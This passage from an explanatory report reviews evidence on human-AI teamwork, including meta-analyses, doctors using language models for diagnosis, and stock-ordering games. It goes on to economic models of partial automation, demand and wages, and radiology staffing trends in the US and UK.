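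In all three cases, the AI alone eventually performs best if it keeps improving and people do not get better at using it. This result comes from a simplified model and does not show when this would happen. Training could delay this by teaching people to notice when the AI is repeating what they already know. People also remain useful for longer when they have information that the AI lacks, such as what a patient said at the bedside.

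## What experiments on human-AI teams have found

In experiments from the early 2020s, human-AI teams on average did better than people alone (augmentation), but not better than whichever of the two did best alone (synergy). *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

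The experiments used different scores, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. The human-AI combinations scored −0.23 compared with the better of the person or the AI alone, which would be a loss of 2.3 points on a test with a standard deviation of 10 points. They scored 0.64 compared with people alone, which would be a gain of 6.4 points on the same test. A gain of that size would put the average person with AI ahead of about three-quarters of people without it.

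| Combination compared with | Results included | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | All | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Better party alone | All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Better party alone | Deciding between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Better party alone | Creating something open-ended | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Better party alone | Person more accurate than AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
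| Better party alone | AI more accurate than person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The results varied so much that the overall average is a poor guide to any particular team. Much depended on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. Vaccaro and colleagues describe a set of experiments in which people from the same pool used an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time on each task. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, so they would have done better to copy its answers. People identifying birds were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI.

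Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Another reason is that the human-correction condition is harder to meet when the AI is more accurate.

Results also depended on whether the task involved deciding or creating. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), a summary from the researchers' own university, lists spotting deepfakes and diagnosing patients as examples of deciding, and summarising posts and making images as examples of creating. The gain on creative tasks could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task probably was not. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each produced a complete answer, and the person then chose. Creative work may be easier to share because the AI can fill in routine parts while the person supplies the idea. Only three of the experiments assigned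 the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance, too few to show whether that works better.

The meta-analysis stopped searching for studies seven months after ChatGPT appeared, so most of its AI systems predate current language models. Newer models are far better at writing and programming, which could help with creative work, but they also outperform people on more decisions, where human-AI combinations did worst. The figure for augmentation is probably too high, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that studies with favourable results were more likely to be published.

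Laboratory tasks also tend to remove the context that experts use. Participants usually get a fixed set of facts, while a doctor in a clinic can ask the patient another question or look up an old scan. The meta-analysis also included only experiments that tested the human and the AI separately as well as together, so it leaves out work that neither could do alone.

### Learning when to trust the AI

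Most of these experiments gave people little chance to learn where the AI was reliable. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reviews the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. In the typical study, participants worked through about 30 cases in one session, with no practice, and were never told the right answers. Only ten papers included any condition with this kind of feedback.

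Synergy averaged 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, though the difference could be due to chance. The gap was wider when the AI also explained its answers. Synergy was then 0.30 with feedback (interval −0.18 to 0.48) and clearly negative without it (−0.31). This may be why Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no difference on average. An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, and people may need to learn that some of those answers were wrong before they can use explanations well.

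This evidence is suggestive at best. Only 24 of the 370 results came from conditions with both explanations and feedback, and no study assigned feedback at random, so the studies that offered it may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues also warn that slow or unreliable feedback hinders learning. A shop manager finds out within weeks whether the stock ran out, but a doctor who sends a patient home may never find out whether the diagnosis was right.

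### Ordering stock

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) did find synergy in an experiment on ordering stock. In a classroom, 69 people played a game based on real sales data. In each round, the player decided how much of a product to order, knowing that unsold stock cost money and that customers who found the shelf empty were lost. A standard formula recommended an order, and a language model either gave further advice or made the decision, depending on the version of the game.

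| Who decided | Average score (based on profit) |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Language model, guided by a person every four rounds | 0.464 |
| Person, advised by the formula | 0.466 |
| Language model, advised by the formula | 0.482 |
| Person, advised by the formula and the language model | 0.534 |

People advised by both earned about 10 per cent more than the better of the two parties working alone. The "person alone" still had the formula, as many real stock managers do, so the experiment did not test unaided people.

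Players helped by noticing things the language model had missed. In one game, some orders never arrived, but the formula kept counting them as on their way, so it recommended ordering too little. The model did not always detect this, and players who noticed it ordered more. The players had much the same skills as the model but made different mistakes.

A group's average score can show synergy even if no individual gains from working with the AI. If weak players copy the AI and strong players ignore it, the average may beat both the AI's score and the average unaided score, although nobody has beaten the better of their own unaided score and the AI's. Baek and colleagues could not check this player by player because nobody played the same game both with and without the model, but they could compare groups. For example, 70 per cent of people might fall below some level even when each is given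 the better of their own unaided score and the AI's. If only 40 per cent of those working with the model fall below that level, at least 30 per cent must have done better with the model than the better of those two scores.

They estimate by this method that at least 30 to 60 per cent of players gained, depending on the game. These estimates are probably somewhat high, because the method looks for the largest gap between groups of only about 20 people. The average individual gain was clearly above zero in just one of the three games.

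### Doctors and language models

The best-known trial of doctors using a language model found almost no benefit. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. All could use their normal reference sources, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4. Graders marked the doctors' diagnoses, reasoning and proposed next steps. The median score was 76 per cent for doctors with GPT-4 and 74 per cent for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

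GPT-4 is now an old model, and later trials found larger gains. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues) tested 58 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) had the AI write its own assessment, compare it with the doctor's and point out the differences. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) used difficult kidney cases. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) gave 46 skin doctors an assistant called CORA that cites medical sources for its answers.

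| Trial | AI model | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Qazi and colleagues | GPT-4o | 43% | 71% | About 83% |
| Everett and colleagues | Customised GPT-4 | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | GPT-5 | 37% | 58% | 77% |
| Chanda and colleagues | Llama-4 Scout with CORA | 71% | 83% | 88% |

The trials scored answers differently, so scores are comparable only within a row. The figure for CORA alone is calculated from Chanda and colleagues' counts of when the doctors and CORA were right. The AI alone had the highest score in every row, although in Everett's trial its lead over the doctors using it could be due to chance. None of the five trials found synergy, but the four later ones found augmentation.

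Both groups of doctors in the Pakistani trial had taken the course, so the course alone does not explain why the group with the AI did better. The trial does not show how untrained doctors would have done.

In the kidney trial, the doctors' main problem was failing to accept good advice. They corrected only 85 of the 178 wrong first answers for which GPT-5 suggested the right one. Only one of the 69 answers that were right at first became wrong after a wrong suggestion. This is weak evidence that the doctors could resist bad advice, because GPT-5 was right so often that they probably saw few wrong suggestions.

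Chanda and colleagues tested resistance to wrong advice more directly. In 48 cases, the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong. Doctors kept their right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of CORA's citations supported its answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. They also accepted good advice more often when they thought a citation supported it, in 77 per cent of cases compared with 34 per cent. The doctors judged the citations themselves, so some may have rated a citation as supportive because CORA's answer had already convinced them.

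Training does not remove this weakness. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial, 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour AI course could consult ChatGPT's advice on six cases. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations for half of the doctors, who scored 14 points lower than the other half.

### From written cases to patients

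Even the "AI alone" in these trials relied on doctors, who had already examined the patients, ordered tests and written up the relevant facts. Goh and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that AI should diagnose patients unsupervised. Even on written cases, doctors outperformed the AI 31 per cent of the time in the Pakistani trial, according to LUMS, the university where Qazi works. Qazi said that these cases involved warning signs and details of context that the AI seemed to have missed.

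In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen Spanish family doctors questioned simulated patients by voice, sometimes with an AI that listened and suggested diagnoses. Their top three diagnoses included the correct one in 75 per cent of consultations with the AI and 62 per cent without it. But in consultations without the AI, the doctors could not look anything up, which they could do in a real clinic. One of the researchers also works for the company that makes the tool.

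*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a much larger trial, with 9,691 patients at 16 Kenyan clinics. The patients saw clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and often work without a doctor. About half of the officers had a tool that checked their notes during the visit. The tool used OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to Michigan Public (2026). In a sample of 2,000 visits, expert reviewers were more likely to approve the diagnoses and treatment plans of officers who had the tool.

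Patients did not clearly do better, however. Treatment failed within two weeks for 2.2 per cent of those whose officer had the tool and 2.0 per cent of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the estimate favoured the tool, but the difference could have been due to chance. With so few failures in either group, even a useful tool could have lowered the rate only slightly. Experts judged 92 per cent of a sample of the tool's most serious alerts to be mostly or entirely safe and appropriate, but officers followed only about 20 per cent of them in full.

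### Novices and experts

When an AI's answers are good enough to copy, less skilled people tend to gain the most from it. If the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, a novice who is right 60 per cent of the time gains 30 percentage points by copying it, while an expert who is right 85 per cent of the time gains only 5. To gain more, the expert has to spot the AI's mistakes.

Customer support seems to be a case of this kind. In the study of customer service agents mentioned earlier, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that novices gained far more than experienced staff from an AI assistant that suggested replies during conversations. The researchers attribute this to the AI passing on the habits of the best agents, which experienced staff already had. The study did not test the AI on its own, so it is evidence of augmentation but not of synergy.

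Wrong advice does more harm to people who lack the skill to reject it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which radiologists saw incorrect AI suggestions about mammograms. Inexperienced radiologists then got only 19.8 per cent of the scans right, and even very experienced ones got fewer than half right (45.5 per cent).

Between these extremes, novices and experts can gain about equally. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* reports a test in which 42 Chinese orthopaedic doctors diagnosed 40 cases before and after seeing suggestions from the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Mid-level doctors' scores rose from 42 to 69 per cent and senior doctors' from 59 to 83 per cent. The doctors saw the same cases twice and there was no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about each case again.

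Mid-level doctors with AI scored ten points higher than seniors without it, so if these gains hold up in practice, a hospital could give them work that seniors now do without AI. But seniors with AI still scored more than 14 points higher than mid-level doctors with AI. How much that lead matters depends on how serious a mistake would be and how often the AI gives wrong advice that only an experienced doctor would reject.

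## Why automating part of a job can raise the value of the rest

An operator's pay depends on more than accuracy. The accounting clerks earned more once they had the spreadsheet, even though they didn't make its sums more accurate. After automation, the value of the human part of a job depends on how well it complements the automated part, how many people can do it, and how much more customers buy when the price falls.

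### When every task has to go right

Some products are worthless if a single step fails. The economist Michael Kremer modelled this in 1993 and called it O-ring production, after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In this kind of production, the value of the output depends on the quality of every task multiplied together, so one task done badly reduces the value of good work on the others.

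Suppose a product takes ten steps and works only if all ten go right. If nine of the steps each succeed 90 per cent of the time, a worker who improves the tenth from 90 to 99 per cent raises the share of good products by 3.5 percentage points. If machines then make the other nine steps 99 per cent reliable, the same improvement adds 8.2 points. The worker's improvement is now worth more than twice as much, because a failure at another step is less likely to ruin the product. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes David Autor's 2015 argument that more reliable automated steps increase "the value of the remaining human links".

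In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) add the worker's time to the model. A worker divides a fixed day among several tasks, and when a machine takes one over, the worker spends the freed time on the rest. The economist Alex Imas sets out the equations in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* If a worker with h hours and productivity a does all n tasks, output is (ah/n)ⁿ. If machines of quality θ take over k of the tasks, output is θᵏ(ah/(n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

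Suppose a worker splits the day equally among four tasks, and the quality of each task equals the share of the day spent on it. Output is the product of the four qualities, (1/4)⁴ = 1/256, or about 0.004. The firm then rents machines to do two of the tasks at a quality of 0.2, slightly worse than the worker's 0.25. The worker can now spend half a day on each remaining task, so output rises to 0.2² × (1/2)² = 0.01, more than two and a half times as much. Leaving aside the rent, the firm would gain from using machines for these two tasks as long as their quality was above 0.125, half the worker's original quality.

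This result assumes that twice the time produces twice the quality. If quality rises only with the square root of time, the machine has to be at least 71 per cent as good as the worker was. A job whose remaining tasks don't improve with extra time would gain nothing from a machine that is worse than the worker.

The model also explains why firms may automate several tasks at once. Suppose the machines in this example have a quality of 0.5, and each rents for the equivalent of 0.03 units of output. Automating one task raises output by only 0.015, so it isn't worth the rent. Automating two raises output by 0.059, just short of the 0.06 in rent. But automating three raises it by 0.121 for a rent of 0.09. A firm that judged the tasks one at a time would never start, even though it would gain by automating three together.

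### When the last task goes

The worker's gain lasts only while the worker does some task better than the machine. Suppose the firm has automated three tasks in the four-task job and is considering automating the fourth.

| Machine quality | Output if the worker does the last task | Output if machines do all four | What the worker adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.064 | 0.026 | 0.038 |
| 0.6 | 0.216 | 0.130 | 0.086 |
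| 0.8 | 0.512 | 0.410 | 0.102 |
| 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.656 | 0.073 |
| 1.0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |

Better machines make the worker more valuable at first, because good work on the last task no longer goes to waste. The worker's contribution peaks when machine quality is 0.75 and then falls. At a quality of 1.0, the machine does the last task as well as a person who spends all day on it, so the firm would pay the worker no more than the rent of one more machine.

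Firms also have the most to gain from automating the last task. Imas imagines that automating any one task costs $10 million. If the job has 19 other tasks that still need a person, the firm spends the money and keeps paying the salary. If it is the only task left, the firm saves the whole salary. Imas therefore worries more about long-haul truck drivers, whose work is mostly one task, than about management consultants, who have seven or eight. As a reader commented under the article, the consultants will become more and more valuable, then suddenly lose that value.

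Many forecasts of job losses use exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could speed up or take over. According to a well-known estimate from 2023, AI could affect at least half the tasks of about 19 per cent of American workers. Gans and Goldfarb argue that such measures overstate job losses when tasks depend on one another, because they leave out the value that automation adds to the remaining tasks.

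The order of the tasks matters too, according to *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026). Suppose AI can do three of a job's six steps. If the three are consecutive, AI can do them in one run and a person can check the result once. If they alternate with human steps, someone has to hand over the work and check it three times. Both jobs are equally exposed to AI, but AI saves much more time in the first.

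Some evidence from firms fits these models. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 study by Hampole and colleagues. The study found that higher average exposure to AI reduced demand for labour, but that demand could rise where the exposure was concentrated in a few tasks, because workers moved their effort to the other tasks.

### Which tasks the machine takes

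The O-ring example treats all tasks as equally hard, but the clerks' pay depended on whether software took over the easy tasks or the hard ones. In Autor and Thompson's formal model, machines take over tasks in order, starting with those that need the least expertise. An occupation's pay rises until machines can do its most expert task, then drops suddenly. Employment rises at first, as less expert workers enter the occupation, then slowly falls. In this model, each advance in automation raises total output but leaves some workers worse off.

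To test the model, Autor and Thompson measured expertise using official job descriptions. They assumed that these descriptions include rare, specialised words only when necessary, such as "conduits" in the description of an electrician's job. They scored each word by how rare it is in American school and college reading and how closely it is tied to particular subjects, then averaged the scores for each occupation. Occupations one standard deviation higher on this scale paid about 18 per cent more in 1980 and 36 per cent more in 2018.

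The measure is crude. Dental assistants score higher than computer scientists, who earn more than twice as much. Managers' scores are also unreliable because the descriptions of their work are full of vague phrases such as "improve efficiency".

Autor and Thompson then compared task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to see which tasks each of the 303 occupations had lost or gained. When an occupation's expertise score rose by a tenth of a standard deviation, its pay rose by about 1.8 per cent and its employment fell by about 5 per cent, relative to other occupations. Occupations whose number of tasks rose, by contrast, tended to gain both pay and jobs.

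For the two kinds of clerk, employment times average hourly pay is roughly what employers spent on one hour of work from every clerk.

| Occupation | Year | Employed | Real hourly pay | Total pay for one hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers and accounting clerks | 1980 | 1.62 million | $13.07 | $21.2 million |
| | 2018 | 1.11 million | $18.17 | $20.2 million |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 1980 | 0.54 million | $14.30 | $7.7 million |
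| | 2018 | 1.48 million | $12.43 | $18.4 million |

Each bookkeeper earned 39 per cent more in 2018, but employers spent about 5 per cent less on bookkeepers in total. Employers' total spending on stock clerks more than doubled, although the clerks' skill had become less valuable.

The pattern holds across occupations, but weakly. On its own, the change in expertise explains only about 3.5 per cent of the differences in pay growth and about 2 per cent of those in employment growth, so it is a poor predictor of either for any one occupation. Four occupations, including telephone operators and textile machine operators, departed sharply from the pattern. Their employment collapsed because of automation and foreign trade, whereas in the model every occupation keeps some tasks that machines can't do.

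Those four occupations matter most in the test of cause and effect, in which Autor and Thompson predicted how each occupation's expertise would change if it lost all its routine tasks, which computers were likely to take over. The prediction matched the changes in pay with or without the four occupations, but it matched the changes in employment only without them. The result for pay is therefore more secure than the result for employment.

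### Judgment as the skill that remains

The part of a job that requires expertise may change. In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) distinguish the skill of carrying out an improvement from the judgment needed to notice that one is possible, and assume that tools replace the skill. In their model, a worker finds another worthwhile improvement with probability γ and otherwise stops. If each improvement is worth M, the expected total value is γM/(1 − γ).

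Suppose one designer has a γ of 0.5 and another has 0.9, so their work is worth M and 9M. If a tool doubles M, the first designer gains M and the second gains 9M, so better tools widen the gap between people with good and poor judgment. Agrawal and colleagues expect AI to narrow inequality at first, by making skill in carrying out the work less valuable, and perhaps to widen it later.

Agrawal and colleagues also argue that full automation may become less likely as tools improve, because full automation requires someone to specify the judgment in advance, and better tools make good judgment worth more. This argument is weaker for an AI that can find improvements by itself. They accept that generative AI supplies some judgment, so judgment is not a permanently human part of the job.

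### Whether customers buy more

Even if each worker becomes more valuable, a firm may need fewer of them. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, gives a condition for employment to grow. If A is output per worker, w the wage and D(p) the quantity customers buy at price p, the number of workers is L = D(p)/A. If competition keeps the price equal to the labour cost, p = w/A, then a 1 per cent rise in A changes employment by (ε − 1) per cent, where ε is the elasticity of demand, so employment grows if ε is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

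Suppose output per worker doubles and the price halves. The industry then needs 50 per cent more workers if customers buy three times as much, but 25 per cent fewer if they buy only 1.5 times as much.

The American textile industry gained jobs during one period of automation and lost them in another. Output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century, but people bought a hundred times as much cotton cloth, so making it took roughly three times as much labour. In 1958 the cotton and synthetic cloth industry employed more than 300,000 production workers, and by 2011 it employed 16,000. Employment in steel fell from more than 500,000 to 100,000 over the same period. Foreign trade explains some of these losses, especially since the mid-1990s, but Bessen attributes most of the decline in manufacturing jobs to technology and changing demand.

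Bessen argues that people put a new product to its most valuable uses first. When cloth was expensive, many people could afford little beyond basic clothing. As the price fell, they bought more clothes and eventually curtains. Once they had most of what they wanted, further price cuts sold little extra cloth. Bessen shows that for several common patterns of customer preferences, the price elasticity of demand is above 1 at high prices and below 1 at low ones. An industry that keeps automating would therefore gain jobs for a time and later lose them.

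This theory suggests that AI will create the most jobs in services that many people want but can't yet afford. Evidence from earlier computers is only mildly encouraging. In *Automation and Jobs*, Bessen (2017) found that computer use between 1984 and 2007 was associated with job losses in manufacturing, where he expected demand to be less elastic, and with a weak increase in jobs in other industries.

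Rising pay also limits employment growth. If output per worker doubles at a constant wage, the price can fall by 50 per cent. If the wage rises by 39 per cent, as the bookkeepers' did, the price can fall by only about 30 per cent. Customers then buy less than they would have at the lower price, so the industry needs fewer workers than it would have at the constant wage. For skill, pay and employment all to rise, demand has to be elastic enough to overcome this effect, and enough people have to be able to learn the harder work.

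### Coal and labour

People who expect AI to create jobs often mention the Jevons paradox. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that using coal more efficiently could increase the total amount burned. Efficient steam engines needed less coal to do the same work, but they made steam power cheap enough for many new uses. In the comparison with AI, human labour corresponds to coal.

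*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) gives two conditions for the comparison to hold. Demand for the work has to be elastic, and technology has to be a poor substitute for the human skill involved. Its model assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1/2, so technology can't easily make up for a lack of skill. If technology and skill have equal weight in such a model, doubling the technology raises output by only a third, because skill limits output, but it makes an extra unit of skill 78 per cent more productive.

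AI could break the second condition. An efficient steam engine still burned some coal, so enough new engines could always raise total coal use. But a fully automated service uses no operators, so selling more of it creates no work for them.

### The cost of the last few errors

Firms may stop short of full automation because it costs too much. Li and colleagues start from the finding that AI models improve predictably with more data, computing power and size, but that each increase helps less than the last. A firm can therefore get good accuracy fairly cheaply but must pay a great deal for near-perfect accuracy. It might spend least by buying a moderately accurate AI and paying people to do the rest of the work.

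Suppose a task costs $1 million a year to do by hand, an AI that is 90 per cent accurate costs $100,000, and halving its errors doubles its cost. Suppose also that people handle only the cases the AI would get wrong.

| AI accuracy | Cost of AI | Cost of people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $50,000 | $200,000 | $250,000 |
| 90% | $100,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| 95% | $200,000 | $50,000 | $250,000 |
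| 99% | $1,000,000 | $10,000 | $1,010,000 |

The cheapest choice is to automate 90 per cent of the work and leave the rest to people. This example favours partial automation by assuming that the firm knows which cases the AI will get wrong. If people have to check every answer to find the errors, their labour costs much more.

If the AI becomes 100 times cheaper, the best choice moves to 99 per cent accuracy, at a total cost of $20,000. Partial automation is still cheapest, but people now do a hundredth of the work instead of a tenth, so the firm would have to handle ten times as many cases to keep the same staff. Its costs have also fallen tenfold, so staffing again depends on whether the elasticity of demand is above 1. If customers will accept the remaining 1 per cent of errors, the firm doesn't need the people at all.

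Li and colleagues applied their model to 420 visual tasks, using a survey of 3,778 workers and experts. They estimate that if each firm pays for its own system, it is worth automating only about 11 per cent of the labour cost of these tasks, mostly through partial automation. The share rises sharply if all firms can use one shared system, because they split the cost of developing it. Firms that adopt the shared system typically automate most of the task and leave a small part to people.

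They conclude that collaboration between people and AI will last rather than give way to full automation. But it could last while involving very few people. If a general-purpose model is already accurate enough for a task, the firm also avoids the expensive final step, because it does not have to train the model further. The cost argument is therefore a better reason to expect some human work to remain than to expect the number of operators to grow.

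### Models in which the demand for labour falls

*Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) points out that AI can make junior staff more productive while firms hire fewer of them. Juniors often do simpler tasks that AI can now do, such as summarising documents and basic coding. The risk of reduced hiring is smaller where juniors do more complex work.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) argue that firms have most reason to automate tasks that earn workers a rent, meaning more than they could earn elsewhere. The displaced workers then move into lower-paid jobs. This is a problem for the optimistic models, because if automation raises an operator's pay, it also gives the employer a stronger reason to automate the operator's remaining tasks.

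In the model of *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), labour income collapses near full automation if the set of tasks that need people shrinks faster than AI and other changes raise the value of human work on the remaining tasks. If that set halved every year while the value of human work in each remaining task rose by 50 per cent, total labour income would fall by a quarter a year.

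Workers' pay can rise even as their share of output falls. If that share drops from 60 to 50 per cent while output per worker rises by half, pay rises by a quarter. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that the falling labour share accounted for 16 per cent of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. People still did most kinds of work in that period, so it is weak evidence about an economy close to full automation.

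Bessen's model treats textiles as a small part of the economy, so customers' incomes do not depend on what happens to textile workers. That assumption fails if many industries automate at once. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models firms whose workers are also their customers. Suppose automating a job saves a firm $20,000, but the displaced worker then spends $30,000 less on the products of the ten firms in the industry. The firm that automates bears only a tenth of that loss, $3,000, so every firm automates. Each job automated leaves the firms as a group $10,000 worse off. In this model better AI makes the problem worse, because each firm also hopes to take sales from its rivals and they can't all succeed.

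The size of this effect depends on who receives the money and what they spend it on. In the basic model, the firms' owners spend none of their extra profit on the industry's products, and displaced workers replace only part of their lost income. Few workers spend most of their pay on one industry's products, so the model is unrealistic for textiles or accounting. It is more realistic for mass-market businesses as a whole, if AI displaces workers across the economy faster than they can find new jobs.

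## Radiology: better image-reading software and more radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, or ten at most. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Hinton said in 2025 that his forecast had concerned only image analysis, and that he now expects radiologists to work with AI.

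Following the advice would have been risky even if the forecast had been wrong by only a few years. British radiologists train for nearly six years, so those who started in 2016 became consultants, the most senior grade of hospital doctor, around 2022. If Britain had stopped training radiologists in 2016, nearly all its new consultant radiologists since around 2022 would have had to come from abroad.

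### Staff, pay and scans

Quiroz-Gutierrez takes the American figures below for the number of radiologists from Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia; for pay from the medical website Medscape; for vacancies from the recruitment site RadBoard; and for caseloads from the *Journal of the American College of Radiology*. The remark on American training comes from a 2025 article by Deena Mousa, which the law firm Reed Smith summarises. The British figures come from the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, which every department answered.

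| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | About 10% more in 2026 than ten years earlier | 4,396 full-time-equivalent consultants at the end of 2025, up 4.3% in a year |
| Pay | $571,000 on average in 2025, up 9% in a year | Set on national scales, so a poor guide to scarcity |
| Unfilled need | 7,469 advertised jobs in May 2026, 1,470 of them open for over 60 days | 2,313 more consultants needed in 2025, a 32% shortfall |
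| Training | Programmes not keeping pace with demand (2025) | 2,137 trainees in 2025, growing 5% a year; 11 applicants per place, up from 4 in 2013 |
| Scans | Caseloads up 25% from 2018 to early 2025 | Complex scans up 9% in England in 2024–25 |

The British shortfall is the college's estimate of how many more consultants safe care requires, not the number that hospitals are trying to hire. In 2025, 38 per cent of departments had a recruitment freeze, twice the share in 2024, because their hospitals were short of money. But hospitals also spent £362 million on outside companies, extra shifts and temporary staff to get scans read, enough to have paid for more than 3,000 consultants. Even so, nearly a million scans in England waited over a month for a reading in 2025, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *NHS spent £1.4B on radiologist shortage fixes in 5 years*.

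Some of the jobs advertised in America are to replace radiologists who left the profession. AuntMinnie's *ARRS*, a conference report, cites a finding that the share of radiologists leaving each year rose from 1.1 per cent in 2014 to 2.5 per cent in 2022.

### Why hospitals still need radiologists

The growth in scans is the best-documented cause. The number of complex scans British radiologists had to read grew by 5.9 per cent a year between 2020 and 2025, while the number of consultants grew by 3.9 per cent. Ageing explains part of the increase in scans. Issue Number One, a news site at the City University of New York, cites official figures showing that older Americans have at least twice as many scans as other people.

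But ageing can't explain everything. British emergency departments ordered twice as many CT scans in 2023–24 as in 2016–17, although the number of visits per head of population stayed about the same. Some doctors probably order more scans to save time, or to protect themselves against lawsuits, but the evidence on lawsuits is thin. Issue Number One reports that 38 per cent of American radiologists have faced a malpractice suit, but other doctors order most of the scans, and that figure does not measure how many they order out of fear.

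Radiologists also do much more than read images. British consultants spend 48 per cent of their time on reading and reporting, including sessions with trainees. They spend another 16 per cent on meetings where specialists discuss patients, and the rest on duties such as teaching and advising other doctors. If software halved the time spent on reading and reporting, a department would need 24 per cent fewer hours. But if all its work grew by 5.9 per cent a year, as complex scans have, it would need those hours again within five years.

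Herpfer argues that radiologists will use any time AI saves them for their other tasks. This is conjecture, since AI has saved most of them little time so far.

Most of the software also does only a small part of the reading, so a radiologist still has to look at the rest of the image. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports that the FDA, the American medical device regulator, had authorised 1,430 AI devices by December 2025, 76 per cent of them for radiology. But Mousa points out that they cluster around a few common conditions, such as stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer. For rarer conditions and for ultrasound, developers often lack enough labelled examples to train a reliable model.

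A model can also lose accuracy on images from new scanners or different patients. In April 2026, the FDA refused to exempt some radiology AI from review before sale, citing variable performance as one reason, according to *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* in Becker's Hospital Review.

Payment rules protect radiologists' jobs more directly. Medicare and Medicaid, the main American public health insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. It is also unclear who would be liable if an AI working alone missed a cancer. Hospitals therefore have good reasons to keep their radiologists, but nobody has measured how many jobs depend on the payment rules and the uncertainty about liability. Measuring this would require software that could do the whole job and a place where the rules allowed it to.

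### Whether AI raised the demand

Quiroz-Gutierrez suggests that AI has increased the demand for scans by making imaging faster and cheaper, but does not estimate the size of this effect. Any increase that comes from faster reading depends on AI actually speeding up reading. In Britain, 58 per cent of departments use AI to help interpret images. Of these, 73 per cent report no change in their workload, 15 per cent an increase and 13 per cent a decrease.

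Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, told Imaging Technology News (*Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?*, 2026) that AI detection tools can slow radiologists down because they have to work out which of the findings are real.

There is better evidence that AI has added to radiologists' work when it is used at an earlier step, to help take the images. About a third of the British departments that use it this way say it has increased their workload, twice as many as say it has reduced it. The college suggests that this is because faster scanners produce more scans to read. If so, automating one task has raised the demand for people to do the next one. But these are department heads' impressions, and nobody has counted the extra scans.

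*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists in an American hospital system that introduced software for finding blood clots in the lungs. The number of scans for such clots rose by 16 per cent, and the number each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, from 5.3 to 10.4, which might look like a large gain in productivity. Patients' death rates did not change.

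However, if each radiologist read almost twice as many scans while the total rose by only 16 per cent, fewer radiologists must have been reading them. The hospitals may just have given this work to a smaller group. The time from ordering a scan to getting a diagnosis stayed at 3.6 hours, most of which was presumably waiting. Ten scans a month is also a tiny part of a radiologist's work.

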